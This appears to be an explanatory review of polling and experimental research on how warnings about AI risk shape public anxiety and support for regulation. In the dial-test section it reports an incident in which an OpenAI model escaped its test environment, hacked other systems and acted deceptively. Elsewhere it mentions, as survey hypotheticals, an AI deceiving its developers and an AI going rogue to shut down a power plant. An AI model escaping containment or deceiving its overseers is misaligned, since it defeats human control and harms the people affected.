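# How public communication about AI risks affects anxiety and support for regulation

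## Who warns about AI, what the public already thinks, and how effects are measured

Public communication about AI risk includes interviews, open letters, testimony and official reports in which people with some expertise or authority tell a general audience what artificial intelligence might do. Researchers study its effects with methods they earlier used for warnings about climate change, vaccines and mobile phones. They ask which dangers people come to believe in, how people feel about them, and whether people then want rules. Much of the AI research dates from after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

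Most public warnings about AI come from company leaders, scientists and government officials. The leaders of firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind know the technology at first hand and profit from it, so audiences may hear their warnings as candour or as marketing. Scientists such as the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio bring expertise and usually have less to gain financially. In May 2023, members of both groups signed a one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Officials can act on their own warnings. In July 2026, members of both houses of the US Congress introduced bills to require testing before release and a means of shutting down the most powerful systems, while the White House worked on standards with the AI firms, according to Tech Policy Press'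 *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Several steps lie between a message about AI risk and a law. Hearing the message may change a person's perceived risk, which is how likely and how bad they judge a harm to be. The new judgement may bring a feeling, often anxiety, which is an unpleasant sense of uncertain threat. Both may raise support for regulation, which ranges from agreeing with vague "guardrails" to agreeing with safety standards, a slowdown or a ban. That support may lead to political action, such as voting, donating or calling a legislator.

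The order is partly a simplification, since people skip steps. Someone can feel dread before judging how likely the danger is, or adopt a party's position on regulation without thinking about danger at all. A message's effect can also stop at any step. If a message convinces people that AI is dangerous but doesn't change their views on regulation, it would look successful in a study that measured only perceived risk.

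### Perceived risk, anxiety, support and salience

A bus driver two years from retirement might think AI will probably eliminate many jobs and could do worse, so her perceived risk is high. Her anxiety is low, because little of this will affect her before she retires. She supports regulation, and readily agrees when a pollster asks whether the government should test powerful AI systems before release. But she names grocery prices as the country's biggest problem, so the salience of AI, meaning its importance compared with other issues, is very low for her. Whether she counts as "worried about AI" depends on which of these four things the pollster asks about.

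National surveys also show that people tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to individuals, including themselves. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) web survey of 2,519 US adults, run in October 2025, 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% saw it as that risky for the average American. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, with 40% of US adults expecting AI to affect society badly over the next twenty years and 31% expecting it to affect them badly. The gap can be much wider on jobs. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a British survey from May 2023 in which 64% of adults believed that robotics and AI would destroy more jobs than they created, while 14% worried about their own job.

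Pollsters ask less often about how people feel about AI than about what they think of it, so there is less evidence on anxiety. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) divides an attitude into what people think, what they feel and how they act. In its database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies, the vast majority of those from public opinion surveys concern thinking. When pollsters do offer a list of emotions, respondents choose mild ones most often. In a US survey of March 2024, 54% chose "cautious" and 49% "concerned", against 19% for "excited". However, a person can be concerned about something without feeling bad. In a separate 2023 survey, 23% of Americans and 29% of Britons chose "nervous", probably the nearest everyday word to anxiety.

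Support for regulating AI is higher among people who see more risk in it, but many optimists want more regulation too. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, asked 1,330 US adults what effect AI would have on the country and whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. The centre's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 83% of those who expected a very negative effect answered "too little", as did 43% of those who expected a very positive one.

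Concern about AI and support for regulating it are also only loosely linked across parties. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a June 2026 poll in which 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI. In an Annenberg centre survey that summer, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate it. The parties differed by seven points on concern but 22 on regulation, so something besides concern, perhaps a general view of government, must be affecting the answers on regulation.

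Salience, meaning how highly people rank AI among other issues, differs most from the other measures. In a Fox News poll from May 2026, 77% of registered voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A month later, when the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters to choose the biggest issue facing the country from a list, 1% picked AI and 4% ranked it first or second. Respondents can call many issues urgent, but choosing AI from a list means passing over others, such as the cost of living.

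Open questions, where people answer in their own words, give much the same result. In July 2026 Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults to name the country's most important problem, and fewer than half of one per cent gave an answer in the category nearest to AI, the advancement of computers and technology. (Someone afraid of losing work to AI might have said "jobs" and been counted elsewhere, but unemployment and jobs together drew only 1%.) Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, asked registered voters that month which issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. The economy drew 29% of the answers, and AI fell short of the 4% needed to appear in the published table. In the same survey, 51% of adults chose neither party when asked which one they agreed with on AI policy, the highest such share among the twelve policy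 areas.

### Opinion before September 2026

Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organisation, has the longest run of comparable US figures. It asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9%. In June 2026, 37% felt both equally.

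Almost all of that rise came between two surveys, as concern went from 38% in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT came out, to 52% in August 2023. Over the next three years it stayed between 50% and 52% overall but rose among young adults. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited went from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, which brought them level with people in their thirties and forties.

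Gallup and Bentley University ask more bluntly whether AI does more harm than good. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans say more harm, 52% say equal amounts of each, and 9% say more good. The share saying more harm fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before rising again, while Pew's figures stayed level. In 2025, Gallup's results alone would have suggested that Americans were warming to AI.

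In the Annenberg centre's spring survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 26% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The "too little" share was 68% in June and July, a difference that could be due to chance. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Many people must therefore want more regulation without expecting it to work.

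The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports how people expect AI to affect 13 areas of life. Medical research was the only area where more people expected a positive effect (57%) than a negative one (16%). Personal privacy had the worst result, with 6% expecting a positive effect and 69% a negative one, followed by children's safety online and jobs. These are immediate harms, meaning harms that AI causes now or soon. The list did not include existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, so it doesn't show how people weigh that danger against the others. All of these figures predate the public warnings of September 2026.

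### What the wording changes

Roser, writing for the data publication Our World in Data, lined up five US surveys from 2026 to see how far their figures depend on the question. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. The size of the majority is another matter. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked by telephone in March whether AI would do more good than harm in people's day-to-day lives, with no middle answer on offer. Set beside three of the surveys that had one, its results look like this:

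| Survey | What it asked about | Negative | Middle | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Harm or good | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | Effect on the US over ten years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | none | 34% |

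Gallup and Quinnipiac asked nearly the same question, but Gallup offered a middle option. The positive share was 9% in Gallup's poll and 34% in Quinnipiac's, while the negative share differed by only 16 points, so a middle option seems to draw more heavily on people who would otherwise lean positive. Pessimists outnumber optimists by more than four to one in Gallup's figures and by about eight to five in Quinnipiac's, so a campaigner on either side could quote an accurate number and leave a misleading impression.

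In Roser's fifth survey, which Ipsos conducted in October 2026, respondents chose from graded answers. Seventeen per cent called AI extremely bad for society, and only 2% called it extremely good.

British figures vary in the same way. Dreksler and colleagues describe an October 2023 survey in which 48% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 38% thought the reverse. In another, from that August, 25% expected a net negative effect and 14% a positive one, which leaves most respondents somewhere in between or undecided. Dreksler and colleagues add that answers can change a great deal depending on the terminology used or, in questions about automation, the time span given, such as five years or a lifetime.

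Even in its long series, Pew changed the question's wording. In 2021 the question opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", which Pew later dropped. The 2023 jump came after that change, so the new wording cannot explain it.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the wording, though. Quinnipiac polled different people by phone, two months before Gallup's web survey, and asked specifically about daily life. To measure the effect of a middle option alone, a researcher would have to offer it to a random half of one sample and not to the other. The same method can measure the effect of a warning.

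### What a poll, a panel and a survey experiment can show

A poll shows the level of opinion at one time, provided its sample resembles the population. The better US polls draw their samples at random. AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, uses a panel recruited from a list covering about 97% of US households. Each household has a known chance of selection, and recruiters follow up by post, email, telephone and home visits. Opt-in polls take whoever signs up. Roser left them out of his comparison because in one opt-in poll 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, whereas Pew got 3% when it put the question to a random sample.

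Even a good sample is subject to chance error. The margin of error is about 1.8 points either way for Pew's 3,488 respondents and 3.5 for the Annenberg centre's 1,320. It is much larger for small groups. The centre's summer sample included 157 independents, and a percentage for that group can be off by roughly ten points.

A panel is a standing pool of survey respondents, and it is useful for studying change because pollsters can interview the same people again. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how far each person's answers moved among 1,241 people interviewed in both spring and summer. Opposition to new data centers in the respondent's area rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1). The view that government had done too little about AI rose by 3.4 points (−0.3 to 7.1), so there may have been no change. Following individuals removes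 some of the noise, so this second interval is narrower than the one from comparing the two full samples (−2.1 to 7.2).

It also reveals changes in individual answers that averages hide. Average expectations of AI's effect on the country barely shifted between the two waves, but the correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some respondents had changed their minds in opposite directions, and others had probably answered without much thought in one or both waves.

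A panel cannot identify the cause of a change in opinion. Opposition to data centers rose in a year when New York and Texas paused permits for large ones and protesters rallied against them in dozens of states. The protests might have changed minds, or the same grievance might have led people both to protest and to express opposition in the survey. Polls taken before and after a famous scientist's warning have the same weakness, because other news in those weeks could also affect the results.

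In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages and then ask everyone the same questions. In a large sample, random assignment makes the groups similar at the start in age, party, prior worry and other traits, including those nobody measured. Researchers can therefore attribute any later difference too large to be explained by chance to the messages.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 2,000 people take part. Half read a scientist's warning about AI and half read an article on gardening. All of them then say whether they support mandatory safety tests for AI systems. Of the 1,000 gardening readers, 630 say yes, and of the 1,000 who read the warning, 680 do. The treatment effect is the average answer of those who saw the message minus the average answer of those who did not:

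68% − 63% = 5 percentage points.

Luck in the draw could account for part of that. The 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 1,000 + 0.63 × 0.37 / 1,000) ≈ 0.042,

or 4.2 points, so the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from 0.8 to 9.2 points. Halving the margin would take four times as many people. Many studies use agreement scales of five or seven points in place of a yes or no, and report the effect in scale points or as a fraction of the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. The invented effect comes to about a tenth of a standard deviation.

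A five-point effect is a net figure. The warning may have won over 50 people in every thousand, or won over 80 and put off 30. The figure also doesn't show whether the message worked through perceived risk, through anxiety or through neither, so careful studies measure those separately. Participants in an experiment read the full message, hear no rebuttal unless the researchers supply one, and answer within minutes. Most of the public never hears a given warning, or sees only a headline. Experiments therefore measure a message's effect on people who take it in, which will usually be larger than its effect on a whole country.

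High starting support sets a further limit, called the ceiling effect. If 86% of people already support a rule, no message can add more than 14 points, and realistic gains are much smaller. A message that persuades one in five of those who do not yet agree, and puts nobody off, adds ten points when support starts at 50% but only 2.8 when it starts at 86%. The invented experiment above would be too small to distinguish 2.8 points from zero. The remaining 14% are also likely to include the firmest opponents, so one in five may be too optimistic. A small treatment effect on a popular rule is therefore weak evidence that the message failed to persuade.

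Ceiling effects are a problem for research on AI messages because many rules start out popular, which leaves little room for a message to raise support. The nonprofit Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, in competitive states and districts, favour a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI. Researchers can leave more room for change by asking how strongly people agree, by attaching a tradeoff to the rule, or by asking about a ban instead of a safety test that nearly everyone would support. Salience has the most room to rise, since only 1% of voters in the Echelon Insights poll chose AI as the country's biggest issue.

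## Warnings of extinction compared with warnings about jobs, children and present harms

People who want AI regulated disagree about which dangers to talk about. Some warn about existential risk. Others say such warnings draw attention away from immediate harms such as bias and disinformation. Some campaigners take the risk of extinction seriously but doubt that talking about it will get anyone to sign a petition. Much of this disagreement is about how audiences react, which researchers can test.

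### The claim that talk of extinction distracts

In June 2023, a month after AI company leaders and scientists signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how to assess extreme risks, reports that a week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who accused people worried about extinction of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human survival exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyber attacks, terrorist content and disinformation.

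Some people who say that warnings of extinction distract from present harms still take the long-term danger seriously. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, some experts thought stories about superintelligence were important but feared that they draw attention away from pressing current issues.

Critics give several reasons why warnings of extinction might distract from present harms. Attention is limited, and extinction makes a better headline than a flawed hiring tool. AlgorithmWatch, a group critical of the extinction argument, describes a line of thinking in which the possible end of humanity matters far more than any other problem, which gives anyone who accepts the premise a reason to put off dealing with bias. Some critics also suspect that technology companies would rather discuss hypothetical future machines than the products they sell now.

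However, a warning about extinction could raise concern about present harms, because people may not have a fixed amount of worry. Someone who hears that an AI system deceived its developers, for example, may find it easier to believe that AI can also mislead voters.

The claim that extinction warnings distract from immediate harms has two versions. One is that people who hear about extinction come to care less about immediate harms. The other is that newspapers, funders and legislators spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem, which could happen even if no member of the public changed their mind. Survey experiments can test only the first version, so their results do not settle the second.

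### What Hoes and Gilardi found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether such narratives distract people from those harms. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology. Study 1 surveyed 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 surveyed 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one study.

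Each participant in a treatment group read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about immediate harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in how lurid they were.

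Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated AI's capability, meaning how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this question combined two things, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In Study 3 they used all three questions.

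The table shows how far the ratings of people who read the extinction headlines differed from those of the control group.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
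| Immediate harms, capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate harms, capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms, likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate harms, likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms, impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate harms, impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

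A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by luck if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The adjustment is necessary because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 preregistered hypotheses (filed publicly before they collected the data). Even if all 69 were wrong, three or four would be expected to pass the usual threshold by luck.

The five extinction headlines made AI seem more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, or 6% to 7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, the same participants moved about 3% of the range, and that result was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. The size of this small effect therefore depends partly on the scale used.

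Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, whereas the distraction claim implies negative ones. Only the increase in Study 1 is statistically significant after adjustment. The one negative estimate is for the impact rating in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact, by 0.42 points out of ten. This estimate narrowly misses significance (adjusted P = 0.051).

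That result is the strongest evidence for the distraction claim, but Study 3 did not reproduce it and found a small rise of 0.11. Study 3 was also larger, and its participants rated every statement, whereas those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. The 95% intervals for Study 3's three ten-point ratings of immediate harms, calculated from the published P-values, go no lower than about −0.2. The simple average of the two impact results is about −0.15. A slight distraction effect therefore remains possible, but a large one would be hard to reconcile with these data. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a more careful claim than their title makes.

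The control group read nothing, so some of the effect could come from reading five alarming items about AI, whatever danger they describe.

In Study 3, all groups, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and less likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if extinction is meant literally. Perhaps people had already given job losses the top rating, or could not picture the end of humanity well enough to rate it.

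In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says the findings show that respondents are "much more worried" about present risks. However, the three questions measured perceived risk, and a person can think extinction unlikely and still be anxious about it. Study 2 included a question on feelings towards AI, and during the project Hoes and Gilardi also asked about support for AI policies, the importance of other social issues and willingness to sign a petition for responsible AI development. The article reports results only for capability, likelihood and impact, so it does not show whether the extinction headlines made anyone more anxious or more supportive of regulation. The researchers also did not check later whether the effects had lasted.

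Wilson, who argues for telling the public more about AI risk, had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence in a pilot study. Afterwards, 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation, and 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. Participants' own reports of how much they changed are less reliable than a comparison with people who read something else, because someone who has just read about a grave danger may feel expected to report a change.

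### A contest between eighteen messages

Campaigners care more about whether a message gets people to act than about whether it changes a rating. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) addressed this question in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, written for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. They believe that AI could cause human extinction and want mandatory safety testing, independent audits and liability rules, but they think campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public. They propose campaigning on everyday harms and using the resulting pressure to win rules broad enough to cover catastrophic harms too. They concede that such a campaign might win only parental controls or age limits for chatbots.

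In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They kept the messages similar in length and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and 2024 vote. They wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

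The researchers used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the strongest and the weakest. They repeated this with different combinations and scored each message by how often respondents picked it as strongest or weakest.

An invented example with one respondent and four messages shows how it works. The messages are about jobs, children, bias and extinction, and she sees three at a time:

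1. From jobs, children and bias, she picks jobs as strongest and bias as weakest.
2. From jobs, children and extinction, she picks jobs as strongest and extinction as weakest.
3. From jobs, bias and extinction, she picks jobs as strongest and extinction as weakest.
4. From children, bias and extinction, she picks children as strongest and extinction as weakest.

The simplest score takes the number of times she picked a message as strongest, subtracts the number of times she picked it as weakest, and divides by three, the number of times she saw each message. Jobs scores (3 − 0) / 3 = 1, children (1 − 0) / 3 ≈ 0.33, bias (0 − 1) / 3 ≈ −0.33, and extinction (0 − 3) / 3 = −1. Researchers often fit a statistical model to the same choices instead of counting them.

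In the real test, each respondent answered 15 questions with four messages apiece, so each message appeared on average three or four times per person and about 3,500 times overall. Picking the best and worst of four messages shows which message the respondent prefers in five of the six possible pairs. This format also stops people from rating everything highly.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. The three versions of the children message had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as weakest, and existential risk ranked last.

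Existential risk came last or second to last among the six themes in most groups but fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract overstates the result when it calls it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". Women favoured the messages about children more than men did, and the weapons messages appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Each theme had three messages, so one bad message can lower the average considerably. In the mental health theme, a message about an AI therapist that left the speaker doubting reality scored very poorly. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning people chose its messages as strongest about as often as weakest. The existential theme's score also depends on three messages, and better-written ones might score higher.

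A ranking also depends on which items the researchers include. When Clearer Thinking asked people how concerned they were about 16 possible problems with AI, misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. None of these was among the six themes in the MaxDiff test.

### Why a ranking is not a treatment effect

MaxDiff shows which messages people prefer over others. It doesn't show how any message changes their views, because every respondent sees messages on many themes and there is no control group that sees none. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore cannot say how many people's minds the jobs messages changed, or whether the extinction messages changed anyone's.

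To see how much this leaves open, take the four scores from the invented example and suppose that a proper experiment then measured how far each message raised the share of people willing to sign a petition. The scores would fit either of these outcomes:

| Message | MaxDiff score | Effect on signing, first possibility | Effect on signing, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1.00 | +12 points | +1 point |
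| Children | 0.33 | +11 points | 0 points |
| Bias | −0.33 | +10 points | −1 point |
| Extinction | −1.00 | +9 points | −2 points |

In the first case, every message works and a campaign could use any of them. In the second, only one message helps, and the bottom two do damage. The ranking is the same in both cases. A negative score means only that people picked a message as weakest more often than as strongest, and some message has to finish last even if all are excellent.

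Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people do not always do accurately. In the focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, participants cared a great deal about jobs, the winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore win every comparison in a survey and still lead people to retrain rather than take political action.

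The test is still useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, because a ranking helps it choose between messages. But the ranking is much weaker evidence for the broader conclusion that warnings of extinction fail to mobilise people.

### Why extinction might come last

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people might turn away from warnings of extinction.

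The first is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, reminders of mortality cause anxiety, and people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or holding more tightly to what they already believe. If so, a message saying that everyone will die would hold people's attention only briefly.

They also point to people's poor grasp of exponential growth. Something that doubles every month will be 4,096 times as large after a year, and most people guess far too low. Some warnings about AI depend on this kind of growth because they describe AI systems that speed up the development of better ones. The timetable sounds absurd to a listener who expects steady progress.

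The last reason is that people remember information better when they can connect it with their own lives. Most adults have worried about a job or a child, but they have no experience of a takeover by machines. For many people, the closest thing to it is a film, which makes the danger feel like fiction.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested none of these explanations in the MaxDiff study. They acknowledge that they inferred them from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI. Researchers could test the first by giving two groups the same warning about loss of control, with death mentioned in only one version. They could test the second by measuring how well people estimate exponential growth and whether those who estimate it poorly respond less.

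Some of the results fit poorly with the idea that reminders of death are enough to put people off. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also call mass death to mind, yet they scored better than the existential ones. In the focus groups, the subject of children led participants to talk about teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots, yet that theme did not do poorly either. A lack of personal reference fits the results better. Trippenbach and colleagues also use personal reference to explain why a 1983 television film about nuclear war moved its audience, since many viewers remembered bombed cities.

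They also cite Google searches, which stayed very low for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement and were near zero for "AI regulation" until news of a teenager's suicide spread in August 2025. They call this evidence illustrative, and it is hard to draw firmer conclusions from it, since a person can support regulation without searching for it.

A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe the warning. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated existential harm as less likely than immediate harm, and people who think a danger is unlikely have little reason to act on it, regardless of how they feel about death or exponential growth.

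### Dial tests and a real incident

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran into disbelief when it held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in the summer of 2026. Participants turned dials up or down as they listened to show how they were reacting. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one in late July and one in August. The summary names no client, but it calls the script that praised AI's promise the "opposition", which makes it clear enough that the firm was looking for the best case for safety rules.

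The script for regulation started with current problems, including jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy. It then moved to emerging problems and then to future ones, such as people using AI to cause a catastrophe or AI becoming a threat by itself. It finished with six measures, among them government testing, mandatory incident reporting, a "kill switch" for emergencies and tighter controls on chip exports.

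In the first round, participants supported the six measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. But the script did not make catastrophe seem plausible. It relied on warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did little to persuade conservatives.

Before the second round, Engagious replaced those warnings with a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a sizable persuasive effect, and that dangers that had looked like fearmongering in July now seemed real.

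This suggests that people may reject warnings of catastrophe because the warnings lack an example, but the evidence is weak. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants or their dial scores. It also changed several things in the script between the rounds, adding an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood and replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with one about dehumanisation. The second round took place in a different month with different people, who might have reacted differently even to the same script.

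The order of the script has even less support. Before starting its research, Engagious already expected that speakers should establish current problems first, then use the credibility they gained to introduce catastrophe. It recommends that order but describes no test of a script that put catastrophe first, so the second round might have gone just as well with the incident at the start.

Conservative participants accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to the general idea of "more regulation". Some liberals liked the measures but expected companies to ignore them or government to enforce them badly.

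### Leaving extinction out

The FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on how to present social issues, by contrast recommends avoiding stories of catastrophe altogether. Its toolkit for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), lists two unproductive storylines, "techno-dystopia" and techno-optimism. The institute, which writes openly for "progressive movements", wants people to see AI as something that humans design and control, and to support public oversight that protects poor and minority communities from biased systems.

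The research for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (May 2026) was larger than the other message tests. The methods supplement describes three survey experiments with 7,867 US adults. Participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions. Having a control group that saw no message makes it possible to estimate treatment effects, which the MaxDiff test could not do.

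Two versions of a message explaining that AI reproduces the flaws in its training data lowered agreement that AI is unbiased by about 3% compared with the control group. Two messages about the people who build and run AI systems reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4% and 6%. Saying that AI "echoes" society's biases had little effect by itself, but a version that added a point about powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5%.

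None of the messages in these experiments mentioned extinction, so the FrameWorks Institute never compared a warning about extinction with one about bias. Its case for keeping extinction in the background comes from interviews and group discussions. The institute reports that participants who had argued that AI might one day take over seemed reassured when they read that AI has no consciousness, and then talked more about what people could do with the technology. This evidence comes from a small number of conversations. The case also depends on a link between consciousness and danger that many of those who warn of extinction would reject, since a system could do great damage without being conscious.

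The surveys also asked about support for policies, including independent audits and a new federal regulator. The institute's published graphs show effects on understanding but not on policy support. The toolkit nevertheless tells advocates that talking about power increases support for regulation. The published evidence for this comes mainly from interviews, in which participants proposed measures such as stricter industry rules after reading a message about power.

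The survey experiments are also old. The institute ran them between July 2022 and March 2023, so the first came before ChatGPT's release and the last only months after it. Explaining AI as a process that finds patterns in data may work less well on people who have since spent years talking to chatbots.

### How the findings fit together

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction headlines raise the perceived risk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction messages rank last when people choose what would make them act. These results are compatible, because the message that raises the most concern may not be the one that prompts the most action.

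Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the control group, 20% think AI could cause human extinction and 10% sign a petition for safety rules. Among those who read about extinction, the figures are 30% and 12%. Among those who read about jobs, they are 21% and 16%. The extinction message raises belief in extinction risk much more than the jobs message does (ten percentage points against one), but the jobs message raises signing more (six points against two). Both messages increase signing, and concern about jobs need not have fallen in any group.

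There are good reasons to expect this pattern. People initially think existential harm is less likely than immediate harm, so a message has more room to raise their estimate of it. They may already believe that AI threatens jobs, so they learn little from a message about jobs, but it reminds them of something they have a stake in. A message can also strengthen a belief without making it strong enough to act on.

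Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 57% were concerned about jobs and 60% about relationships. Extinction finished far behind jobs in the message test, even though about as many people worry about loss of control as about jobs.

People may support regulation even when a warning prompts few of them to act. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked US voters which harms should bring major financial penalties for AI companies. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Seventy per cent supported penalties if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was therefore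 nearly the same for a loss of control as for harm to a child, although a power cut is far less serious than extinction. Approving a penalty in a survey also takes less effort than signing a petition or making a phone call.

The practical advice is harder to reconcile than the findings. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on jobs and children and leaving broad rules to deal with catastrophe. Engagious recommends starting with jobs and children, then raising catastrophe in the same speech. FrameWorks recommends leaving catastrophe out. All three wanted to win support for regulation, but none has compared its approach with the others' in a randomised experiment. All their tests took place before the public warnings of September 2026, which may have changed how familiar the danger sounds.

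Hoes and Gilardi came closest to running the missing experiment. They randomly assigned people to read about extinction or immediate harms, and in at least one study they also asked participants to sign a petition. Comparing the two groups' signature rates would show which warning prompts more people to act, at least among those who read five headlines on a screen.

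## Fear, anxiety and hope as responses to a warning

Among people who believe the same warning, some call their political representative and others change the subject. In the 1990s the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why people respond differently to fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behaviour by frightening them. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) applies the model to public warnings about technology and the environment.

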